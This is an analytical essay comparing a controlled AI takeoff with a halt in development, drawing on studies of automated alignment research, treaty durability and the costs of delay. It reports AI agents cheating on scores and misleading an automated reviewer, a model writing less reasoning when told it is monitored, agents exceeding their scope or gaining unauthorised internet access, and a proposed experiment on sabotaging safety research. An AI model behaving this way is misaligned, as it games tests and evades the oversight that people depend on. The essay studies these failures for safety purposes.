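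Three to five tests went into each score. For every test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean across the tests, so an agent could not do well by improving the model on one test alone. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it one-third.

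The best methods reduced all ten failures. For each failure, they also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement was often partial. In some further runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed less than a third of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the humans could not use scores to improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that low-cost trial and error is valuable, but a poor test of whether the agents or the humans have better ideas.

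One smaller experiment is closer to what a controlled takeoff would need, because the AI researcher was slightly weaker than the model it was fixing. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been improving its results on the same audit used for its final score. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, whereas under Plan A expert-level AIs would eventually prepare the way for superintelligence, which is a much larger step.

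Chen and colleagues confirmed that Opus agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the experiment gives little idea of how often monitors would catch an agent that was.

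### Two rejected papers

Alignment researchers also have to decide what to try and what would count as an answer, and AI agents have done much worse at that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them, which bears directly on alignment. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

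They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help only for problems such as a bug in the surrounding software. Nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

Their judgement was much weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was supposed to design could not exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

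Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Some of the organisers, as they disclose, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The organisers repeated one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same faults, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better. The study also gives some reason to trust the agents. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

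The two studies' findings are quite consistent. The agents raised a score when they had one to raise, but settled for too little when they had to judge for themselves whether they had learned anything important.

### Problems without a score

Much of alignment research can't be scored reliably. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success. They worry most about fuzzy tasks that humans systematically misjudge, such as deciding whether a new model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. Researchers can't safely test for scheming by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal. Capabilities researchers have an easier task because they can usually measure what they want directly.

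Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose researchers start by giving even odds that a model is scheming. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming double with each one, reaching 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose all ten studies share an assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would pass as easily as an honest one. At the start, there was a 5 per cent chance that the assumption was false and the model was scheming, and the favourable results do nothing to rule this out. After all ten results, the probability that the model is scheming is (0.05 + 0.0004) / 0.5504, or about 9 per cent. Researchers who treated the studies as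 independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90, even if every study were competent.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI could also produce far more research than people have time to check, and some of its arguments might eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow. Copies of one model might all make the same mistake, which weakens Alexander's comparison between billions of AI experts and ten thousand human ones.

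Human researchers working during a halt would face the same fuzzy questions with fewer experiments to correct them, so the argument does not support relying on people alone. The history that Belrose describes shows how such work can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues want to train agents that can do fuzzy tasks reliably. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but they cannot confirm that it has if they cannot judge performance on the harder task. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, for example by having two AIs debate each other. Existing versions of this method do not explain how to combine the smaller judgements when the evidence overlaps.

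Alignment experiments may also take too long. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so studying them would take many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, which would be alarming in a race. Plan A calls for holding capabilities at expert level while alignment catches up.

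### Written reasoning and unauthorised actions

Chen and colleagues detected cheating partly by reading the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Developers also check this text for dangerous intentions, but it is becoming a less reliable indicator of what models do. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write down much less of its reasoning. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

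OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives some reasons for caution about these results. They came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore behave better than its predecessor but be harder to check. This would complicate a controlled takeoff, which depends on confirming that models behave well before each further step.

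New designs could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers. These pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to take the lead towards an industry standard. Regulators in a controlled takeoff could refuse to approve such designs, so this evidence counts more heavily against the present race than against Plan A.

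The unauthorised actions of AI agents in the summer of 2026 also damaged trust. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, researchers had sounded optimistic a few months earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face did the most to change that. Supporters of a halt can fairly point out that these agents were weaker than the ones Plan A would keep under guard for five years. Defenders of Plan A can answer that the companies were racing and took far fewer precautions than the plan requires.

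Developers did learn from the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a known failure, much like the results for the ten known failures. But even no failures in 300 cases would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. Later in September, an OpenAI research model still gained internet access it was not supposed to have.

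### Judging the evidence under commercial pressure

In *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff*, Arnold argues that people are bad at weighing this sort of evidence and deciding whether to train the next model when a competitor is about to release a new product. The signs of danger are serious enough to deserve some thought, but the evidence is unclear, and the company would find it extremely convenient if its current safeguards were good enough.

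Arnold believes AI may be able to help align AI. However, he is fairly confident that some of the necessary work requires "precise conceptual reasoning" before any experiment, and he accuses Anthropic of being averse to such reasoning. It is hard to decide whether a project needs it, and he thinks people are very biased when they do.

OpenAI's release of Astra fits his description, though it does not prove bias. The company reported that one of its main safety checks had become weaker, pointed to better results on other tests, and went ahead with the release. A disinterested regulator might have made the same decision, but OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

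Arnold thinks either strategy could relieve this pressure if a trusted third party could decide whether the next training run proceeds and enforce its decision. A halt would probably relieve it more, because companies would have no stronger model to sell. Under Plan A, much of the pressure would move from the companies' staff to the regulators. Arnold concedes that supporters of a halt are biased in the other direction, although they are not the ones rushing to build AI. After years of arguing that alignment is extremely hard, they might be slow to accept good evidence that it isn't.

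### Results that would change minds

More success on known failures should persuade few supporters of a halt, since they do not consider these the hard part. They would have better reason to reconsider if AI agents made a conceptual advance in alignment that human experts had missed but could verify afterwards. Researchers could use Kirgis and colleagues' method to look for such an advance, by giving agents the questions from a series of unpublished papers on alignment theory. A participant in an online debate about alignment asked for something stronger, an explanation of why the chance of a model's good behaviour failing to carry over to new situations would quickly approach zero. The participant did not mind if finding it took several rounds of work with frontier models.

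Supporters of a controlled takeoff should become less confident if agents keep getting better at engineering, hacking and persuading reviewers while their research judgement stays poor, because AI would then be approaching D faster than U. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment to help measure the danger, in which one team gets an AI to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If the second team kept missing serious errors planted by today's models, five years of research by expert-level AIs would be much less reassuring. Proof that a closely monitored AI had sabotaged safety research without anyone noticing at the time would be worse, because Plan A relies on getting honest work from AIs that nobody yet trusts.

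Researchers could run most of these experiments on existing models, now or during a halt. The results would be less informative about stronger systems, whose abilities might develop in a different order. Somebody would eventually have to build expert-level AI to find out whether it is both useful and controllable, and supporters of a halt think the first attempt could cause a catastrophe that prevents a second.

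## How long an agreement would last and how it would end

Plan A sets aside the last five years of a ten-year agreement for guarded expert-level AIs to work on alignment. If the agreement broke down in its seventh year, companies would be racing again with far stronger AI, quite possibly before anyone had solved alignment. A halt faces the same danger for longer, because many of its supporters want it to last for decades. The AI Futures Project writes that "the shutdown deal will probably break down eventually". Lifland says this risk is his main reason for preferring Plan A to Plan S.

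### What could break it

The leaders who sign the agreement will leave office. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive two American presidential elections in its first ten years and seven in thirty. If each election had a 5 per cent chance of producing a president who pulled out, the deal would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving two elections and a 70 per cent chance of surviving seven. Xi, who is 73, would be in his mid-eighties by 2039, so China might well have a new leader too.

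A dispute over an unrelated issue can also end an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* points to the START and New START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023. New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Shifts in power are harder to guard against. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can show whether a country is keeping its obligations but cannot give it a reason to go on accepting them. Plan A attracts China by letting its companies catch up, which Washington would find hardest to accept. An agreement that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even if negotiators found terms that suited both governments in 2029, those terms might suit neither a few years later. Covert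 projects would also need fewer chips as AI methods improved, so inspectors would have to keep getting better to maintain the same level of trust.

Fear of AI might do less to hold a deal together than its supporters hope. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one participant argued that each country can gain an advantage by building AI slightly more powerful than the agreed limit, because it keeps the whole gain and shares the added danger with everyone else. More frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it a little. Another participant replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when cheating would pay. The first accepted this, but said that the deal would then be holding for a reason other than fear. The first participant's argument is weaker for large violations, since a government would have no reason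 to commit one that it thought would probably kill everyone.

An agreement can also fail without anyone leaving it. Inspectors might lose access to some sites, or exceptions might multiply until the limits no longer restrained anyone. The AI Futures Project's term "deal decline" covers this kind of decay as well as collapse.

### Lifland's estimate

Lifland puts the risk that the deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent, split about evenly between the two, with a wide margin of error. War games are one source of the worry. A defender of Plan A who had helped to run several told Arnold that regimes of this kind often broke down, although governments could make leaving harder. War games help to identify ways a deal could fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it would, because players compress years of diplomacy into a short exercise and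 have nothing real at stake.

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The project's scenario presents the consequences of Plan A as predictions, but by this estimate the deal has only slightly better than even odds of lasting as long as it does in the story. Lifland refers readers to the project's supplement *Deal Decline* for details.

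Neither figure covers thirty years, so comparing a controlled takeoff with a long halt requires extrapolation. The simplest assumption is that the risk stays constant. A deal with a 37.5 per cent chance of declining within five years has a 62.5 per cent chance of surviving them, which corresponds to a risk of about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, half of all such deals would fail within seven and a half years. The chance of survival would be 39 per cent over ten years (0.625^2) and 6 per cent over thirty (0.625^6).

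A constant rate probably overstates the risk in later years. It implies a 61 per cent chance of decline within ten years, above the 48 per cent that Friedman reports. If Friedman's and Lifland's figures are both right, the annual risk must fall to about 3.6 per cent after the first five years. If it stayed at that rate, a deal would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting thirty years.

Past treaties suggest a lower risk than 9 per cent a year. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, START and New START for about 27 before the suspension, the Washington Naval Treaty for 13 and the Iran agreement for about two. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted 56 years so far. That makes four failures in 129 treaty-years, or about 3 per cent a year. Without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the rate would be 5.5 per cent. The sample is tiny and the choice of treaties is arbitrary. The count also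 leaves out alleged violations before a treaty ended. The United States, for example, had accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty for five years before withdrawing from it. Dissolution alone accounts for half of Lifland's risk, or about 4 per cent a year, which is in line with this record.

### A ten-year takeoff and a thirty-year halt

The risk of decline matters because a long halt has to survive more years than a short takeoff. Let s be the chance that an agreement lasts as long as planned, G the chance of a good outcome if it does, and B the chance of a good outcome if it breaks early. The overall chance of a good outcome is s × G + (1 − s) × B.

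Suppose a ten-year controlled takeoff has a G of 0.80 and a B of 0.45. Suppose also that a thirty-year halt has a G of 0.95, because people have had longer to prepare, but a B of 0.35, because they have learned less from advanced AI by the time the race resumes. These four numbers are invented, and only the effect of changing them matters.

| Yearly risk of decline | Deal lasts 10 years | Deal lasts 30 years | Good outcome, ten-year takeoff | Good outcome, thirty-year halt |
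|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 9% | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

At 9 per cent a year, the controlled takeoff is much better. The two are equal at about 1.3 per cent, and at 1 per cent the halt is slightly better. Lifland similarly thinks that if the risk of decline were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

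A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* said the main case for Plan A over Plan S is that a deal against all AI progress cannot last for millennia. Few supporters of a halt need it to last nearly that long. But on these invented numbers, even thirty years is too long unless the agreement is considerably more durable than most arms treaties.

### What sceptics of a controlled takeoff would change

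Someone who doubts that AI can help align its successors would reject the 0.80. They might also lower the 0.45 if they think a takeoff that breaks down leaves the world closer to disaster than it was at the start. People also disagree about the state of the world after a halt breaks down. If governments had reduced the number of chips, nobody could restart the race quickly, but a large stock of idle chips would make the new race faster than the old one. The table shows the effect of each change.

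| Change to the numbers | Takeoff at 9% | Halt at 9% | Takeoff at 1% | Halt at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Takeoff: G falls to 0.50 and B to 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Halt: B rises to 0.50, because chips are scarce | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Halt: B falls to 0.20, because chips have piled up | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

For a firm sceptic, then, the halt is the better choice even if it will almost certainly break down. This may explain why supporters of the two strategies often talk past each other about agreements breaking down. One opponent of Plan A agreed that breakdown was a big problem that people should work on during a pause, but did not see it as a reason to build stronger AI.

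The yearly risk of an agreement ending might also differ between the two strategies. If that risk were 9 per cent for a controlled takeoff, a thirty-year halt would at least match it on the original numbers as long as the halt's yearly risk was no more than about 3 per cent. Arnold argues that a halt is simpler, which could help to justify such a gap, since a simple rule gives governments less to disagree about.

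The calculation disadvantages the halt in one respect by giving every broken halt the same value, whether it fails after two years or twenty-five. If the risk of breakdown were a constant 9 per cent a year, the halts that broke down would have lasted nearly nine years on average, and the broken takeoffs only about four. Lifland replies that the quality of the time matters too. If either plan dissolved after three years, researchers under Plan A would already have used improved AIs for alignment work and better decision-making, while those under Plan S would have gained time but done much less useful work.

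Real estimates of G and B would require knowing how much each extra year improves the odds of solving alignment. The defender of Plan A who described the war games said that an attempt was under way to survey respected thinkers on this question. The defender expected large gains from having years or decades of spare time instead of none, and thought that only a very strong belief that current alignment plans are doomed would justify rejecting Plan A. That fits the second row of the table, where the takeoff's prospects must fall a long way before the halt is the better choice at 9 per cent.

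### Overhang

During a halt, factories may go on making chips that nobody can use for frontier training. Plan S would let the factories expand, but only slowly and under close regulation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario thought this was a mistake that might make the whole plan harmful, because the takeoff after the halt would be much faster. The commenter was especially worried about research into cheaper and more efficient chips, which could continue for decades.

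Even if the world's usable computing power grew by only 15 per cent a year during a halt, it would be 66 times larger after thirty years. If the AI Futures Project's rule for cuts in compute (six times slower for a tenfold cut) also worked in reverse, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the halt would then take about two weeks, 26 times faster. The rule may not hold so far outside the range it was meant for, but the example shows why a treaty that doesn't cover chip production could defeat its own purpose.

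An overhang would also build up under Plan A, and much faster. Davidson's "dry tinder" estimate was also two weeks, but for only three years of construction. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, if the deal breaks down, the plan is to destroy the chips built since it was made. That could return compute to roughly its earlier level, but the published methods and the expertise companies had gained would remain. One reader of the AI Futures Project scenario worried that a collapse would leave dozens of laboratories able to attempt superintelligence, up from one or two.

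A halt can avoid much of the problem if governments limit chips from the start. The MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips. It allows supervised production to continue, but the stock of chips would level off at five years' output if factories made the same number each year and chips wore out after five years, as one participant believed most do. A treaty that reduced production would shrink the stock.

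The commenter who criticised Plan S gave several reasons why hidden chips might become scarcer too. Hiding them could come to seem more outrageous, new staff at a covert site might report it, intelligence agencies would have more time to look, and owners might be tempted to sell their chips to a buy-back programme. These trends would work against the growing danger from covert projects, though a well-funded state project could resist most of them.

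A deal to dismantle the chip industry would go further. Its proponent expected that if the deal failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier systems again, and could use that time to negotiate another deal. China's experience somewhat supports this estimate. A participant in the same discussion cited press reports that former ASML employees had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in China by 2025, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. The participant dated the effort to about 2019, so if China meets that target, one part of the supply chain will have taken about nine years, even with trained engineers and state money.

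The proponent also thought the world might be better placed to develop AI after a long delay. If the great powers became as friendly over the next century as France and Germany have become since 1926, they could restart development with much less fear of one another. An *AI 2040* author replied that a deal that had neither advanced AI nor made much use of it would have achieved less than Plan A, even if the later takeoff were very slow. The proponent accepted that the idea is less promising if the deal is likely to break early or if the world is not improving. Such progress can also be uneven, as France and Germany went to war again in 1939.

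### Whether better AI would steady the agreement

Lifland guesses that a halt is more likely than Plan A to weaken over time, because advanced AI developed under Plan A could help invent technologies that make the deal more stable. Better inspection tools and reliable lie detectors could let governments confirm that their rivals were complying, and AI forecasters might persuade leaders that breaking the agreement would hurt them. Lifland is not confident about this, because AI progress could also destabilise the deal. He thinks an all-out race would destabilise it more than Plan A would.

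Advanced AI would also make economies grow faster and at different speeds. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. If the two began at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and the United States could easily overpower China. Under a halt, growth rates would probably stay closer to normal. If one country grew by 5 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, their relative size would change by a factor of only 2.4 over thirty years.

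Plan A proposes confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This could prevent a sudden shift in power, but it would also give the two governments another set of limits to agree on and enforce, and so more to dispute. The country that was growing faster would have the most to gain by ignoring those limits.

One opponent of Plan A did not see a breakdown of the deal as a reason to build stronger AI. This opponent thought that approaching dangerous capabilities might weaken the deal, because governments would already have passed the most natural place to stop. After governments had agreed to raise the limit several times, one more increase would seem less like a violation. Friedman also sees a danger in building valuable data centres where a rival can destroy them. In a crisis, each side might feel it had to use its centres or lose them, and a false alarm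 could lead to seizure or sabotage.

Whether AI makes the agreement more or less stable probably depends on which uses arrive first. Inspection tools would help a great deal if they worked before AI had transformed the economy, but far less if they came afterwards. Governments could influence the order by funding verification research now. Much of that research would not need frontier models, so it could also support a halt.

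### Who would lift a halt, and on what evidence

Governments could also end a halt because they decide it has achieved its purpose. Defenders of Plan A complain that the MIRI draft has no plan for this. Arnold replies that the draft creates an international body that can change the rules, and that this body could judge whether to end the halt once developers produced credible safety cases. He sees little point in specifying more now, because the people deciding will know far more than anyone does today.

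Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to consent to end the halt. This protects the halt against one impatient government, but it could also lead that government to withdraw and cause the agreement to collapse. Suppose Chinese officials found a safety case convincing and American officials did not. China could wait, perhaps for many years, or it could withdraw and resume development alone. Withdrawal would become more tempting the longer the halt had lasted and the more a government wanted what AI could provide.

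The two camps would also ask for different evidence. The defender of Plan A who answered Arnold thinks it is enough to show that people could control a system even if its goals were wrong. Many supporters of a halt would want evidence that the system's goals were right, or would wait for humans with enhanced intelligence to judge the question. The 2025 public letter calls for broad scientific consensus and strong public support, but a treaty would have to specify who counts as a scientist and how large a majority makes a consensus.

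The same defender asked whether a body that began approving AI development would simply be running Plan A. In most respects it would, and Arnold largely agrees. He points out that MIRI also wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and he thinks the strategies differ mainly in what governments aim for in the near term once they control the race. His argument does not apply to people who want a permanent ban, such as the group Stop AI.

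For everyone else, the dispute is mainly about when to start a controlled takeoff and how much to learn beforehand. One worry is that a long halt would end in a rushed takeoff. Arnold answers that governments able to choose the speed of the takeoff could also choose a slow one after the halt. He is right if governments end the halt deliberately, but if it collapses, nobody will be able to choose the speed, which will depend more on the number of chips in the world than on any plan.

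### A short halt followed by slow scaling

The two strategies are easy to combine. Plan A starts with a halt of roughly six months to a year, and the version of Plan S that Lifland finds most attractive would last at least three to five years. Governments would then allow AI to reach the level of top experts and eventually superintelligence, but much more slowly than under Plan A.

The strongest practical reason for an opening halt is that inspectors need time to install their equipment, and engineers would still have to develop some of it. One critic of Plan A wanted the halt to last several years, to interrupt the companies' momentum and make people treat training any new AI as dangerous work that requires care. The critic would feel safer about Plan A if corruption in the American government fell sharply after the 2028 election, or if tools for improving public reasoning began to work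 in practice. The critic thinks many such tools do not need better AI; community notes, which let users of a social network correct misleading posts, worked without language models.

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the downside of a longer opening halt. Suppose a four-year halt before a ten-year takeoff raises G from 0.80 to 0.85, because regulators are better prepared, and leaves B at 0.45. The agreement would have to last fourteen years in total.

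| Yearly risk of decline | Ten-year takeoff alone | Four-year halt, then ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 9% | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The halt is worth adding if the risk of decline is below about 3.3 per cent a year. If the risk starts at 9 per cent a year and falls to 3.6 per cent after five years, as Lifland's and Friedman's estimates together imply, the two plans are equal at 0.63. None of the differences is large compared with the uncertainty in the numbers. Someone who broadly accepts Plan A would therefore probably lose little by agreeing to a halt of a few years, while someone who thinks regulators would otherwise make terrible mistakes would probably gain a lot. For example, if G is 0.60 for an immediate takeoff and 0.85 after the halt, the combined plan scores higher even when the risk is 9 per cent a year, at 0.56 compared with 0.51.

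The combination still has weaknesses. Companies would press for an early restart from the first day, and a government could call the halt temporary with no intention of ending it. If chip production continued at full speed, four years would be enough to build a serious overhang. A cap on production should therefore begin with the halt and remain in place when training resumes, so that if the agreement collapsed at any point, the resulting race would be slower.

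The treaty would also have to specify what happens if the two governments cannot agree when the four years end. Arms control offers two models. New START had a fixed term of ten years, could be extended once by up to five, and lapsed when the extension ran out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members met and made it permanent. The default would favor whichever government wanted to race if the halt lapsed automatically, or whichever wanted to stop if it continued. As a compromise, negotiators could agree in advance on a small first increase in the training cap, with the halt continuing above that level until both governments approved the next step.

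## What waiting costs and who holds power meanwhile

Restraining AI development, whether for four years or forty, delays cures and discoveries that only stronger AI could produce. But companies could keep finding uses for existing AI during a halt. According to Semafor, current capabilities could drive innovation and growth for years even if frontier development stopped, provided that companies built more data centres. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo expects AI frozen at its mid-2026 level to change the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years.

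The research institute RAND modelled a similar choice, between embracing autonomous AI agents and limiting AI to tools. In its simulations, the economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster from 2025 to 2045 and ended nearly four times larger than the economy with tools alone. A steady 3.8-point gap would make it only about twice as large, so simulations with very fast growth probably raise the average a lot. RAND also assumed that developers solve safety and alignment, which supporters of a halt doubt.

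### Plan A's boom

Plan A slows AI development, but its economy still grows faster than any in history. In the scenario, output is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and governments use tradable compute permits to stop it from more than doubling in any year. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement. That is an average of 70 per cent a year.

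By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a citizens' dividend, and on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* two of the authors put it at $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they need materially, but he also expects the social upheaval to be "bewildering and scary", with today's political factions destroyed and rebuilt.

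Séb Krier, a policy specialist at Google DeepMind, doubts that growth will reach even 50 per cent in 2032. He thinks the authors move far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all labour. The authors answer that he ignores their detailed arguments for fast growth.

Other forecasts of economic growth under rapid AI progress are much lower. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic's research institute, describe three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* discusses growth of 10 per cent a year by 2035, a figure that one of the researchers expects economists to find insanely high and AI enthusiasts insanely low.

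| Forecast | Growth per year | Size of the economy after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by 2035 | 10% | 2.6 times |
| Jones and colleagues, extreme scenario for 2030 | 15% | 4 times |
| Plan A, average for the 2030s | 70% | 200 times |

thezvi finds Plan A's projections too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would still make sense with much less growth. If the critics are right, the dividend would be far smaller, but a halt would also cost less.

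### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A, and calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Bostrom rejects the comparison and likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

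His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97 per cent.

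People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. Let p be the risk of launching today, and suppose safety work cuts it by a fraction g each year. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest after a wait of

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or with no wait if the result is negative. The table applies his formula to several cases.

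| Yearly fall in risk | Risk low enough to launch | Best wait, starting risk 20% | Best wait, starting risk 50% | Best wait, starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. A thirty-year halt would be best if launching today had about a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone and the risk fell by about 1 per cent a year. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept figures like those, but few other people would.

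Bostrom then finds that discounting future years of life or being averse to risk lengthens the optimal wait, while expecting life to be much better after superintelligence shortens it. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This resembles Plan A more than an immediate halt, but Plan A's ten years are longer than is usually optimal in Bostrom's models. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

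If medicine improved before superintelligence arrived, fewer people would die during the wait. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, halving the death rate from the outset would extend the best wait from 9 years to 15. Plan A's expert-level AIs might achieve something like this, though Bostrom warns that clinical trials would prevent them from doing it quickly. Under a halt, medical progress would depend on human researchers and specialised systems.

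In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Someone can therefore care about existing people, the focus of Bostrom's paper, and still want to wait if they think the starting risk is high enough.

### Future generations and other dangers

Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the online discussion of the paper, he agreed that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, wishes that his count of life-years misses. If extinction would also prevent countless future lives, a delay of a few decades matters much less than even a small increase in humanity's chance of survival.

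But a long wait leaves humanity exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), weighs these background risks against the risk of launching superintelligence. If only humanity's survival counts, and superintelligence would end the background risk, the best wait in years is (1/r) × ln[p × (b + r) / b], where b is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, p is the AI risk at the start and r is the yearly rate at which the AI risk falls. The table again assumes that p is 50 per cent and r is 10 per cent.

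| What counts | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for existing people | 9 years | 19% |
| Human survival, with b at 1% a year | 17 years | 9% |
| Human survival, with b at 0.1% a year | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Human survival, with b at 0.01% a year | 59 years | 0.09% |

Counting future generations can therefore turn a case for a decade's delay into a case for several decades. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. Most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, so b should be well below the chance of a terrible disaster.

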